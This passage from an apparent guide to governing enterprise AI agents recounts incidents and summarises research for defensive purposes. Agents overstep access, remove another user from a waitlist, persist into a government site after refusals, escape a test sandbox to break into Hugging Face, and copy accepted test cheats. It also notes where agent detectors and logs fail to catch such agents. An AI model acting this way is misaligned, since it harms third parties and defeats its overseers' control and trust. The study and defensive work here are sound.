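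ABC News first reported the incident on 10 August 2026, and the next day the Australian Signals Directorate published a notice that relies on the ABC report. The AI Incident Database dates the incident to 30 April. Much of the detail comes from Andrew and the messages his agent sent him, and accounts differ on the order of events. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* (2026) says the agent removed the other member before Andrew asked to move up. Schneier on Security's *AI Genie in the Wild* (2026), which quotes the ABC's text, and Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) both put his request first. The booking company told the ABC that it doesn't discuss specific security matters, and Anthropic did not respond.

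If Andrew asked first, the removal is close to a textbook case of specification gaming, because taking someone off a list does move everyone else up. It is also overstepping, since the gym can't have meant to let one member cancel another's place. According to The Next Web, the security researcher Florian Roth objected that Andrew had asked for something no legitimate feature could provide. That is a fair point, but people often make such requests without knowing whether a system allows them, and a human assistant would probably have said that the list was full.

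A company could easily end up in Andrew's position. An agent that books travel or orders supplies works in other firms' systems, where the company cannot check the access controls or restore what the agent deletes. The directorate recommends that a person review and approve an agent's actions, particularly when they involve third-party services or other users. A journalist quoted by The Next Web now tells his agents to use only the options open to an ordinary user and to ask before doing anything irreversible. Such instructions are easy to add, but PocketOS had similar rules.

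On 18 June 2026, an internal OpenAI model was researching public health spending as part of a test. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the model gained unauthorised access to a government site that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, after the site had repeatedly refused its requests. *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the agent opened public and non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. OpenAI said the information accessed included aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Neither OpenAI nor the government had found evidence that the agent opened patients' records, but the government was still investigating whether it had reached three other systems.

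The access went unnoticed for weeks, until OpenAI, by its own account, discovered it in August while reviewing cases in which its models had behaved unexpectedly. Hall (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s agent hacking Australia is a warning for governments everywhere* that the company notified the government on 10 September, 84 days after the event, by writing to a general email address. The message took another five days to reach the national cyber security centre, according to Coker (2026) in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*. The public learned of the access from Albanese on 24 September, Australian time. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) has since described emails and texts that show delays within the government as well.

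The word "hacked" may be too strong. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, examined archived copies of the site, which suggest that the site may have directed visitors to data that required no login. OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend" but didn't specify the actions, and neither side has released the agent's logs. If the archived copies are a good guide, the site's operator had published more than it meant to, and the agent's fault was persisting after repeated refusals. OpenAI was testing an internal model, so the case is weak evidence of how often a commercial product would do this. But the task was ordinary desk research of the kind many companies now give to agents.

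### What OpenAI's harness test found

Five incidents can't show how often agents overstep, because nobody reports the uneventful runs. Experiments can measure this directly, though their conditions usually differ from a company's. Irregular's *Emergent Cyber Behavior* tested agents in a simulated company and found that they sometimes broke through security controls to finish routine office tasks, even though their instructions didn't mention hacking.

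How often an agent compromises systems outside its task can depend heavily on its harness (the software that connects the model to its tools) and its system prompt (its standing instructions). In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their isolated environment and broke into another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI then built a test to measure how often a model compromises outside systems during the same kind of exercise. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's harness and system prompt. In preliminary experiments for Codex, OpenAI's coding product, the rate could drop to less than 1% of its level under the short, generic prompts that OpenAI uses for testing research models.

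This gives deployers a reason to ask what a vendor's harness contains, but the reduction applies to OpenAI's own products. A company that builds a custom agent on the same model writes its own instructions. If these are just a few generic lines, its agent may behave more like the one in the baseline condition. The finance systems team that built the invoice agent can't assume that its agent has the same protection.

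The hundredfold reduction is also a ratio, published without the rates behind it. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent misuses its access in 2% of the tasks where it gets stuck, and that a company's agents get stuck 10,000 times a year. A hundredfold reduction would cut incidents from 200 a year to two, and whether two is tolerable depends on what the agents can reach.

The test conditions were extreme. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous requests, the agents' task was to break into software, and some agents had far more room to reason than OpenAI's commercial products allow. The longer the agents worked, the more likely they were to probe their surroundings. Some of the tasks may also have been impossible. The 898 tasks included 198 (22%) that no model had solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board.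 Most office agents will never face such conditions, so their baseline rate is probably much lower, and the same harness might not reduce it by the same factor.

Companies do set impossible tasks, though, usually by accident. A file has moved, a password has expired or a supplier isn't on the list. The PocketOS agent was stuck on a mismatched credential, the gym class had a waiting list, and the Medicare site had refused the agent's requests. An agent is more likely to do something unacceptable to finish a task if it has no acceptable way to stop. The invoice agent can stop by flagging an invoice for a clerk. The head of accounts payable should count a well-founded flag as a success, because judging the agent only by how many drafts it completes would encourage it to guess.

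### Cheating that spreads

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) examined how agents affect each other. "Reward hacking" here means cheating on a task to pass an automated check, a form of specification gaming. The 17 experiments used six main models and 20,111 agents, counting each model session in each round as a separate agent. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent could therefore report the faulty test or submit correct code that failed it.

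Most of the experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Its behaviour depended heavily on what it could see of other agents' work:

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| A shared record with only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
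| A cheat after an AI reviewer had ruled on it, nearly always to reject it | 34% |

The rates come from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little, but the jump from 4% to 94% is too large to dismiss. Vaid offers two explanations. Agents may take the word "accepted" as permission, and they can also see in the record a method that passes. There is evidence for both. The cheat spread much less when the record marked it as rejected, yet many agents still copied it. When agents working alone were told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and were not told this.

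Warnings worked less well once the system had accepted a cheat. When an honest agent warned its team about the faulty test, 20% of the agents that saw an unlabelled cheat went on to cheat. When the system had already accepted the cheat, 82% cheated despite the warning.

The invoice agent could meet a similar faulty check. Suppose the payment system rejects any draft without a purchase-order number, although some valid invoices don't have one. The agent reuses a number from an old order, the system accepts the draft, and the clerk checks the supplier and the amount and releases the payment. If the harness shows the agent past drafts as examples, this one appears as an approved draft, and later runs may copy it. Checking each run in isolation could miss the pattern, because the agent might behave well until it sees the past drafts.

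Several features of the experiments limit how far the results apply to real tasks. Vaid planted the original cheat in most of them, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. An honest agent had no way to get its work accepted, whereas real tasks usually have an honest solution that passes. The habit also weakened when agents could no longer see the record. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

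Results also differed by model, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid cautions that the ranking of models may depend on the setting, because another study found that an earlier Claude model copied such cheats far more often than a GPT model did. A company that uses several agents should therefore test its chosen model with the shared records it will have in use. Starting each run without past drafts would also reduce the risk of copying, but the agent would lose examples of how clerks correctly resolved unusual invoices.

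## Knowing which agents exist and what they have done

If the invoice agent starts reusing old purchase-order numbers, somebody has to find out which drafts are affected and what caused the reuse. The company must therefore know that the agent exists, what it has done and on whose behalf, but it can easily know two of these without the third.

| What the company doesn't know | Example | What it still knows |
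|---|---|---|
| That an agent exists | A developer runs a coding agent under her own login, and the logs list every file it opens under her name | What happened, and whose work it was |
| What the agent did | The invoice agent's log shows that it queried the vendor list, but not what it searched for or found | Which agent acted, and who is accountable for it |
| On whose behalf it acted | Forty employees put questions to one agent, which answers them all through a company-wide account | Which agent acted, and every record it opened |

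*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats what happened and who was responsible as separate questions. A record can show either one without the other.

### Unregistered agents and orphaned identities

An unregistered agent is one the company hasn't approved or doesn't know about. In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) expect most cases to involve well-meaning employees who want to work faster and may not know that a policy exists. Other cases involve developers who write their own agents, which have no product name or installer.

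Agents can also create more unregistered software, because they install packages, write scripts and schedule them to run. Canale and Soulis express this as a simple model:

Xₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ + σφ)Xₜ + ρAₜ

X is the number of unapproved tools in month t, and A is the number of employees who use an unapproved agent. Each of these employees adds ρ tools a month, and the company retires a share δ of the tools each month. A share φ of the tools are agents, and each agent creates σ new tools a month. If σφ is greater than δ, the total grows exponentially even if no more employees start using unapproved agents. Nobody has measured σ, so we can't tell from the model whether this is happening at any company. Finding agents still matters because, apart from tools that people abandon, a company can only retire what it has found.

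An orphaned identity is an account that stays open after its project ends. Suppose a company tried an agent that sorted suppliers' emails and dropped it after three months. Nobody closed the account, so it can still read the accounts-payable mailbox, and so can anyone who finds its key. The security team can treat any login to the account as an alarm, but only if it knows the account exists. Otherwise the login looks like ordinary traffic from another program. Large organisations have more than 80 accounts, keys and tokens for programs and devices for every human identity, according to *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026). Most of these don't belong to agents, but an abandoned agent's account is easy to overlook among them.

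The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum introduction*, part of an Australian government standard, calls for securely decommissioning agents and protecting their tools, logs and data. Securely decommissioning the email-sorting agent would have meant closing its account and cancelling its keys on the day the trial ended.

### Four ways to find agents

| Method | What it can find | What it misses |
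|---|---|---|
| Endpoint scan (a program that inspects each laptop) | Installed agents, their settings, and agents running at that moment | Agents in the cloud or in virtual machines, and short scripts between scans |
| Network traffic | Connections to known AI services | Laptops away from the office network, models that run on the laptop itself, and services missing from the catalogue |
| Consent records | Outside programs that staff have connected to their work accounts | Agents that use API keys or personal accounts |
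| Billing | Paid agents and model use, wherever they run | Free tools, employees' own subscriptions, and agents bundled with existing software |

Network monitoring works better for chatbots than for agents. Canale and Soulis point out that monitoring shows a connection to a model provider but not which program opened it, so an approved application and a home-made script that use the same provider look identical. Microsoft's discovery service for cloud applications has a list of more than 31,000 applications, but it can't find any that aren't on the list.

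Consent records are often the quickest place to start looking for agents. An administrator can usually list the outside programs that staff have authorised through their work accounts, and the scope each received. Such a list could have shown Vercel that an employee had connected Context.ai's office tool. It would not necessarily have shown that the tool was an agent, because a consent record contains a name and a scope, and many harmless programs receive the same scopes.

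Billing records cover agents that never run on a company laptop, and a monthly charge from a model provider for a cancelled project is a good sign that a key is still in use. But the records arrive weeks late and don't show what an agent can access. Neither billing records nor scans for running programs will find an idle account, because it incurs no charges and runs nothing. To find orphaned identities, a company has to compare its list of accounts with its list of live projects and check when each account last logged in.

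### A test of endpoint detection

Canale and Soulis published their paper in November 2026 together with Agent Detector, an open-source program that scans Windows laptops every hour. They sort the software it looks for into nine classes:

| Class | Examples |
|---|---|
| Command-line coding agents | Claude Code, Codex |
| Desktop agents | Claude Desktop |
| Code editors built around AI | Cursor, Windsurf |
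| Assistants inside other code editors | GitHub Copilot, Cline |
| Programs that run models locally | Ollama, LM Studio |
| Agentic browsers and extensions | Perplexity Comet |
| Frameworks for building agents | CrewAI |
| Home-made agents | A script that calls a model in a loop and runs commands |
| Supporting infrastructure | MCP servers, relays that pass requests to a model |

AI agents can leave six kinds of evidence on a laptop: the software's identity, running processes, network connections, installation records, settings, and a history of use. Claude Code left all six on a test laptop. A home-made agent that did similar things left only a connection to a model provider and a shell (a program that runs commands), so an inventory of installed software would miss it.

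Security teams often catch unknown software by its behaviour, but Canale and Soulis argue that this isn't enough for agents. They describe what a program p leaves behind as a pair:

x(p) = (β(p), ι(p))

β is its behaviour, such as the processes it starts and the timing of its connections, and ι is the identity of the software and of the services it contacts. Take an agent a and an ordinary script b that runs the same commands but contacts a software library instead of a model. These two are "behavioural twins", with β(a) = β(b). A detector f that looks only at behaviour must return f(a) = f(b), so it either misses the agent or flags the script. Agent Detector therefore looks for a program that contacts a known model service and also runs commands.

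The test used one laptop, with 12 synthetic agents and 9 harmless workloads. Most of the agents kept a connection open to a real model provider, using an invalid key, and sent harmless commands to a shell. Three of the harmless workloads were behavioural twins, five were ordinary developer tasks, and one was a loop that had inherited an AI-related setting. Canale and Soulis ran everything five times with a standard user's rights and five times with an administrator's. They counted an agent as detected if the program caught it in most runs. With standard rights the results were:

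| Detector | Agents found, of 12 | False alarms, of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Names of known programs | 0 | 0 |
| Behaviour, common scripting programs only | 9 | 4 |
| Behaviour, any program | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and a routine software installation. With administrator rights, Agent Detector found 11 of the 12 agents, again without a false alarm. It also reported three AI components that weren't agents, as its designers intended. The names-only detector could not detect the synthetic agents because none was a known product.

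The perfect score is much weaker evidence than it looks, partly because Canale and Soulis corrected two of the detector's rules after seeing it fail on the same test. The samples are also small. Even if the nine workloads had been chosen at random, zero false alarms would be consistent with a true false-alarm rate of about a third.

Timing is a bigger problem, because every scan in the main test ran within seconds of an agent starting, whereas a company would scan once an hour. Many model providers share their network addresses with unrelated services, so Agent Detector identifies the providers from Windows' temporary list of recently looked-up names. In a separate experiment with four such providers, it could no longer identify any agent's connection after 295 seconds, although every agent was still connected. An hourly scan would therefore usually miss an agent that keeps one connection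 open.

Canale and Soulis also scanned for an agent that connected only intermittently, to a provider with its own addresses, and caught it in 15 of 40 scans at random moments, or 38%. If the agent worked an eight-hour day, independent hourly scans would have a 1 − 0.62⁸, or about 98%, chance of catching it at least once. If it worked only ten minutes a day, an hourly scan would coincide with it about one day in six, and the chance of catching it on a given day would fall to about 6%. Scans can also miss an agent repeatedly when both run on regular schedules. In the main test, the scans and the agent's calls both came at fixed intervals, and the detector missed this agent in all five administrator runs. A company could reduce that risk by varying its scan times.

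Some agents went completely undetected: one that ran for five seconds between scans, one that reached its model through an unlisted relay, and one inside a Linux environment on the same laptop. Canale and Soulis don't claim to stop a determined employee with administrator rights, and they present their results as showing what each kind of evidence can reveal, not as rates for a company's laptops. A scan takes only about 0.15 seconds, but a clean result is poor evidence that a laptop has no agents.

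When Agent Detector finds an unapproved agent, it asks the user to acknowledge a notice but doesn't block anything. Canale and Soulis reason that blocking pushes people towards personal devices, and that many users only need to learn that a policy exists. The second reason is doubtful, since hardly any office workers in Okta's survey said they had skipped approval because they didn't know they needed it.

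### What a usable record contains

Once a company has found an agent, it needs a record of each step the agent takes. For one step of the invoice agent, the record might look like this:

| Field | Example | Why an investigator needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Invoice agent, production copy | To separate it from test copies and other agents |
| Model version | The exact version, not only the product name | To see whether a problem began with a new model |
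| Instructing person or event | Email received at 09:14, under the head of accounts payable's standing instruction | To trace the action to its origin |
| Tool call | Search the vendor list for "Harlow Packaging" | To see what the agent tried to do |
| Credential | The invoice agent's own token, by reference number | To know what to cancel |
| Result | No match | To understand the agent's next step |

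The record should also show when each action happened and any approval it received. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study that ran existing agent logs through a rule-checking program. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, so the program could do little more than flag risky types of action. Logs collected for research may be less complete than a company's own, but a deployer can check its logs for both fields in minutes.

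Nian and colleagues show that a log can't be used to check a rule if it lacks a field the rule depends on. Suppose the head of accounts payable must approve any draft above £10,000. A check of the log should return "complied" or "violated", but if no entry records who approved a draft, it can only return "undecidable". Logging more entries without that field won't help, so it makes sense to write down the rules first and derive the fields from them.

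Failed attempts also belong in the record. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, is stopped by a policy check, rewrites the message and then gets a person's approval. A log of sent emails would show only the approved message. In the purchase-order example, if the payment system keeps only accepted drafts, nobody will see that it first rejected an invoice with no number and that the agent then reused an old number.

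A record of tool calls may not explain why an agent acted. For example, an agent that ignores an instruction may no longer have it in its context, and the record would not show this. In one study that Shah and Kathrotia cite, methods for shortening an agent's history kept on average only 17% of the limits that users had set. Shah and Kathrotia want the harness to record the source of each piece of text that enters the model's context, and what drops out when the harness shortens a long history to save space. They tested their design on 240 runs with planted faults and report that it located causes that ordinary logs missed.

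The record must also be protected from the agents themselves. Alzahrani and Alaskar (2026), in *Can the Audit Trail Be Trusted?*, tested a multi-agent system for clinical research. Its standard containment kept a compromised agent to its permitted routes, but that agent could still pose as another and corrupt the record of who had done what. Three changes closed the gaps they tested, with little overhead: taking each agent's identity from its credential, limiting access to the owner of the work, and protecting the log. A common way to protect a log is a hash chain, in which each entry contains a short fingerprint of the previous one, so changing an old entry breaks every later link. Nian and colleagues measured a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for checking each action in advance and recording it in a tamper-evident form, which would be barely noticeable in office work.

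### Shared and borrowed accounts

Even a detailed record can point to the wrong party if several agents or people use the same account. If five agents share one API key, the vendor database can record only that someone with the key ran a search. An investigator may be able to match the time of the search against each agent's log, but only if those logs exist and their clocks are synchronized. If one agent misbehaves, cancelling the key cuts off all five.

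When an AI assistant uses a clerk's identity, the drafts it creates carry her name. If one is fraudulent, she may be unable to show that she didn't create it, and a clerk who did create a fraudulent draft could blame the assistant. Booth and colleagues propose a NIST project to look for ways to distinguish agents from people and tie an agent's actions to the person who authorised them.

Giving each agent its own account helps, but several parties may still be involved in one action. In an example from Nian and colleagues, one agent delegates a task to a second, which uses an outside add-on to call a service that returns sensitive data. The log shows the second agent's call, but not that the first agent started the task or how the add-on was chosen. Each agent has to pass on the identity of whoever began the task, and each system has to record it, so that the action can be traced back through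 every step.

### How much to log

TechInformed reports that the six cyber agencies, in their guidance, ask operators to monitor prompts, tool calls, memory, internal reasoning, decisions and actions, and to log changes to identities and privileges. In separate advice from July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) says agents' activity should stay visible throughout a task. Both recommendations make sense for security, but such a detailed log can itself become a risk. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that a complete log may hold the full task, personal data and details of access tokens, which makes it a valuable target. The invoice agent's log would gradually become a second copy of the mailbox and the vendor list, and different people would probably be able to read it.

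Shah and Kathrotia suggest keeping fingerprints and reference numbers in the main log and the full text in an encrypted store that fewer people can open. Most routine checks, such as whether an approval exists, need only the main log. An investigator who suspects prompt injection needs the full text, possibly long after the event. OpenAI discovered its model's access to Australia's Medicare site at least six weeks after it happened, so in a similar case, a company that deletes the full text after 30 days would already have lost it. Keeping the main log for a year or more and the full text for about three months seems a reasonable starting point, though personal data may call for shorter periods.

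Storing records of what agents do usually costs much less than having people review them. Suppose the invoice agent handles 400 invoices a month in six steps each, and the model reads about 80 kilobytes of text at every step. Saving all of it takes less than 200 megabytes a month. At the same size per step, 200 developers whose coding agents take 500 steps a day per developer would produce 8 gigabytes daily. Each step largely repeats the text of the previous one, so a harness that saves only new text needs far less space. Nobody will read 100,000 steps a day, so software has to pick out the few that a person should see, such as refused requests, new destinations and use of a dormant account.

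Scanning for agents also raises privacy concerns for employees. Agent Detector doesn't read prompts or files, but Canale and Soulis acknowledge that its hourly findings form a timeline of when someone works with an agent. They advise companies under EU data protection law to assume that such a scanner needs a formal impact assessment. In France, employers must tell staff beforehand, and those with at least 50 employees must also consult the works council. Companies can collect less data about employees by keeping only the names of tools found on their laptops and limiting detailed logs to what agents do under their own accounts.

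### What OpenAI noticed, and when

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had monitoring, security staff and a record of its own tests, but it found evidence linking its agents to the intrusion only 23 days after the first alert. Its technical report gives the dates. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network. Responders traced it to one of OpenAI's own evaluations, and on-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop. Late on 4 July, an internal service failed. After an alert the next day, responders found that the service had been compromised and took it offline. Testing resumed on 7 July. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected. Another alert came on 19 July, and OpenAI found the evidence linking the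 intrusion to its agents on 20 July.

OpenAI knew the agents existed because it had started them, and it knew from the first day which evaluation the activity came from. Tracing activity within the evaluation was probably harder, because many workloads shared one credential, which OpenAI removed from new workloads after the outage. The most important gap was in knowing what the agents had done, though much of that information was already somewhere in the company. An internal team had seen related behaviour in late May, but its significance was not apparent to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. The monitoring systems also failed to alert the researchers running the evaluation, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

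OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring, which examines models' reasoning as well as their actions, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The company is judging its own system with hindsight. An earlier alert might not have been enough, because people investigated the 27 June alert and let the run continue. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

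Most deployers would start from a worse position. OpenAI's responders could trace the first alert to a known evaluation with people in charge of it. If the same alert came from an unregistered agent on a developer's laptop, the security team would first have to work out that an agent was involved, then find someone who could stop it.

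## How to audit what an agent can reach

An agent's logs record only what it has done. The invoice agent's log would contain nothing about the build server until the agent used the key. To find such a path beforehand, a company has to audit the agent's reach, meaning everything it could get to starting from its permissions.

The audit takes seven steps. No single department holds all the data, so the security team needs help from the people who run each system.

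| Step | Data it uses | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the agent's purpose and owner | The original approval, the agent's instructions, a conversation with the owner | The business department |
| 2. List its identities and credentials | The identity service, the store of keys and passwords, the harness's settings | The identity team and the engineer who runs the agent |
| 3. Work out its effective permissions | Group memberships, roles, token scopes, each system's own access list | The identity team and each system's administrator |
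| 4. Search for stored credentials | Every file, message, log and setting the agent can read | The departments that own the data |
| 5. Add shared services and other agents | Connector settings, scheduled jobs, shared folders | Engineering teams and suppliers |
| 6. Draw the paths | Everything collected so far | The security team |
| 7. Compare reach with need | The written purpose and records of use | The agent's owner and the security team |

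### Purpose, owner and credentials

The written purpose should be specific enough that someone outside the department could use it to refuse a request for access. If it is vague, the owner can later justify almost any access as necessary. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it to keep invoices moving. The vendor and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, but renewing would commit the company to a contract. "Handle invoices" arguably covers the renewal, so a better purpose would be "Prepare draft payments for invoices already received from suppliers on the vendor list," which excludes it.

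The recorded owner may also be wrong. If an employee creates an agent in Entra without naming a sponsor, or business owner, Microsoft makes that employee the sponsor by default. A listed name doesn't show that anyone has accepted the role, so the security team should confirm it with that person. Entra also accepts certain groups as sponsors, which helps when people change jobs.

Teams listing credentials easily miss those that don't appear under the agent's own name. Microsoft Entra creates agents from a template called a blueprint. Compass Security (2026) notes that the blueprint holds the credentials while each agent holds its own permissions, so anyone who steals the blueprint's credentials may be able to act as every agent made from it. Refresh tokens are also easy to miss, because Microsoft normally includes permission for them in an application's initial consent.

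For the invoice agent, the list contains its own account, the account of a test copy and the key the harness uses to call the model. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend regularly checking the register of agents against those actually running, and refusing access to any agent or key that isn't on the register.

### Effective permissions

An agent's effective permissions are what a system will actually let it do after applying all its rules. Microsoft's *Configure permission for an application* distinguishes two cases. When an agent acts for a signed-in employee, its effective permissions are:

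E = S ∩ U

S is the set of permissions the agent has received, U is the set the employee holds, and ∩ means whatever is in both. When an agent runs under its own account with no user present, nothing narrows the set:

E = S

The same entry in a list of permissions can let an agent change one record or thousands, depending on whether the agent acts for an employee or runs on its own. Microsoft's example is a permission to update every user's profile, which lets an agent acting for an ordinary employee update only her profile but lets an agent running on its own update the profile of everyone in the organisation.

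S usually comes from several places. In Entra, according to Microsoft, an agent can inherit permissions from its blueprint and receive more through security groups, direct grants and directory roles. These add up, apart from anything a rule explicitly denies:

S = direct ∪ groups ∪ roles ∪ inherited

A common mistake is to read only the token's scope. The head of accounts payable approved read access to the invoice folder, and the engineer provided it by adding the agent's account to the clerks' group. Clerks save scans in that folder, so the group can also write to it. The agent can therefore change or delete scanned invoices, although nobody decided that it should.

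Connectors can give an agent extra access that is easy to miss. *AI Identity* (2026) notes that an agent that logs in to an MCP server gains access to every tool the server exposes, with no separate credential check for each one. The audit has to include all these tools, even those the agent has never used.

Software can do some of this work. AWS's *IAM policy testing with the IAM policy simulator* describes a tool that calculates whether a set of policies would allow a given action, without sending a real request. When a policy allows or explicitly denies the action, the tool identifies that policy. AWS warns that the results can differ from the live environment, so a harmless real request from the agent's account, such as renaming a test file in the invoice folder, is a useful follow-up.

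### Stored credentials

The security team next searches everything the agent can read for keys, tokens and passwords. Open-source scanners such as TruffleHog and Gitleaks find text that looks like these credentials. The team should run the scanner with the same permissions as the agent, so that it covers the same files and messages. The search should extend beyond code repositories, where teams often stop, because credentials also turn up in mail, support tickets, the settings of the machine the agent runs on and, as Goel notes, error logs.

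Scanners miss credentials that have no recognisable format, such as an email saying that the password is the warehouse's postcode. A scanner that reads only text will also miss a password on a photographed sticky note in a folder of scanned invoices, although a model that reads images might notice it. The scan results also need protection, because they list working keys and where to find them.

For each credential the team finds, it should ask the administrator of the issuing system what the credential opens. In the invoice agent's case, the scanner finds the build-server key in the engineer's script and again in an old email to accounts payable. The build server's administrator confirms that the key can be used to reach the customer database and the backup store.

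### Shared services and other agents

An agent can also affect systems it can't open. The team should ask which people, programs and agents act on what this agent writes, and what it can start or approve. Parisel uses the word "gatekeeping" for an agent that has no access to sensitive data but can approve someone else's access. In a list of permissions, that power could easily look like a minor administrative right.

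The audit is often incomplete because the agent's chain of connections extends outside the company. One practitioner told Elsayed and Jones they were worried that a company's agent might work with a third party's agent, which might itself be connected to other firms. The company usually can't follow such a chain, so it should write "unknown" where its information stops. Leaving that part out would make the agent look safer than the evidence supports.

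Only a clerk and the bank act on the invoice agent's drafts. The team finds that the abandoned email-sorting agent's account is still open. That account doesn't extend the invoice agent's reach, but the team closes it anyway.

### Drawing the paths

The team can now graph what the agent can reach by following every path from its identities until nothing new turns up. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) applies the same rule to delegation. If a user delegates to one agent and that agent delegates to another, both agents can act on the user's behalf. The method also lets a company attach conditions to each link, such as a time limit.

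Each arrow in the drawing should be labeled with the operations it allows, the evidence for it and the date somebody checked it. The evidence should come from a query, a file or a test. Drawings based on design documents tend to be wrong because they show what the engineers intended.

### Comparing reach with need

The team will probably find far more access than the task needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis in which identities used only 1% of their permissions, and a study that found 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more permissions than they needed. Agents receive permissions through the same systems, though neither figure is specifically about agents.

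AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer findings* explains how a company can list permissions, keys and passwords that have gone unused for a set period. The list is a good place to start, but it doesn't show which access is needed. With a 90-day window, access that accounts payable needs only at year end would be listed as unused. If the invoice agent looked up suppliers in the customer database every week, that access wouldn't be listed, even though the task doesn't require it. The owner has to use the written purpose to decide which access is needed.

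An agent's need for access also has several levels. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* separates which tools an agent can see, whether the current step requires the chosen tool, what details the agent enters, how much data the tool returns and what the agent passes to any sub-agent. The invoice agent needs to search the vendor list, but only for the supplier on the invoice. If the payment system fills in account numbers from the vendor list, the agent doesn't need to see them.

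Excess access can be an audit finding even if the agent has never used it. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) describes an agent that checked the identities of a financial firm's customers. Its tools had broad permissions because the firm's access system could not tie a credential to one agent's task. The access review found no misuse, but found that the agent could do more than a case required and that no role justified the extra access. The paper argues that a regulated firm must be able to show that its agent could not have exceeded its mandate, so a log showing no misuse is not enough.

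### The finished record

The record begins with the agent's name, purpose, owner, model version and audit date. For the invoice agent, the rest looks like this:

| System | Path | Access | Needed? | Action taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts-payable mailbox | Direct | Read, ten years of mail | Only the past two years | Moved older mail to an archive the agent can't open |
| Invoice folder | Direct, through the clerks' group | Read and write | Read only | Removed the agent from the group and granted read access |
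| Vendor list | Direct | Read, including bank details | Names and terms only | Hid account numbers from the agent |
| Payment system | Direct; references reach suppliers through the bank | Create drafts | Yes | Limited the reference to an invoice number |
| Build server | Key in a script and an old email | Start jobs, read logs | No | Cancelled the key and blocked network traffic from the agent's machine |
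| Customer database | Build server's stored credential | Read and write | No | Confirmed that no other path exists |
| Backup store | Build server's stored credential | Read, write and delete | No | Confirmed that no other path exists; removed the credential's right to delete |

The build server's logs showed that one nightly job still used the old key, so the engineer gave that job a new key before the team cancelled the old one. The team then repeated the search and redrew the paths. The agent now reaches the four systems it needs, with less access to each than before.

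The team also has to decide whether the agent needs its tool for running short programs. In a similar test in Goel's experiment, an agent with a general command tool used it unnecessarily in four of ten runs. After Goel restricted the agent's tools, it did so in none of the runs, but it completed six tasks instead of seven. A difference of one task in ten could be chance, but the finance systems team should still check, on past invoices with unusual formats, how much work would go to the clerk if the agent didn't have the tool.

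### Configuration audits and capability tests

The procedure so far is a configuration audit, which examines settings, files and accounts. It can't show what a model would do with them, and *Agent-Sentry* (2026) notes that nobody knows an agent's full set of possible behaviours beforehand. Capability and propensity need tests of their own:

| | Configuration audit | Capability test | Propensity test |
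|---|---|---|---|
| Question | What could the agent get to? | Can this model and harness follow the path? | How often does the agent do so in its ordinary work? |
| Method | Query the systems and read the settings | Tell the agent to reach the target | Give the agent normal and awkward invoices |
| Meaning of a clean result | The team found no path | The agent failed with the methods tried | The rate is probably below some limit |
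| After a change of model | Mostly still valid | Repeat | Repeat |

A capability test should give the agent a fair chance to succeed, because a company learns very little if the agent fails after one low-effort prompt. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest taking the best of several attempts, prompting the model to reason in several steps and allowing it more computing time. They also advise testing with different tools and levels of autonomy.

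It makes sense to audit the configuration first, so the team can close some paths and not have to test whether the model could follow them. Tests are most useful for paths the company has to leave open, such as the payment reference.

### Testing in a copy with decoy records

The team should run both kinds of test in a copy of the environment, with the same accounts, groups and tools but invented data. PocketOS intended its agent to work in such a copy, but a real token let the agent delete the live database. So before testing, the team has to replace every real credential in the copy and block connections to live systems.

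Some of the replacements can be honeytokens. *Plant Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions* defines a honeytoken as data whose only purpose is to raise an alert when someone accesses it, and suggests forms such as API keys and MCP server entries. In the invoice agent's test environment, the script could contain a decoy key to a mock build server, which leads to a mock customer database of invented names. The server raises an alert when anyone presents the key. An alert on opening the script would be less useful, because the agent may have innocent reasons to read it.

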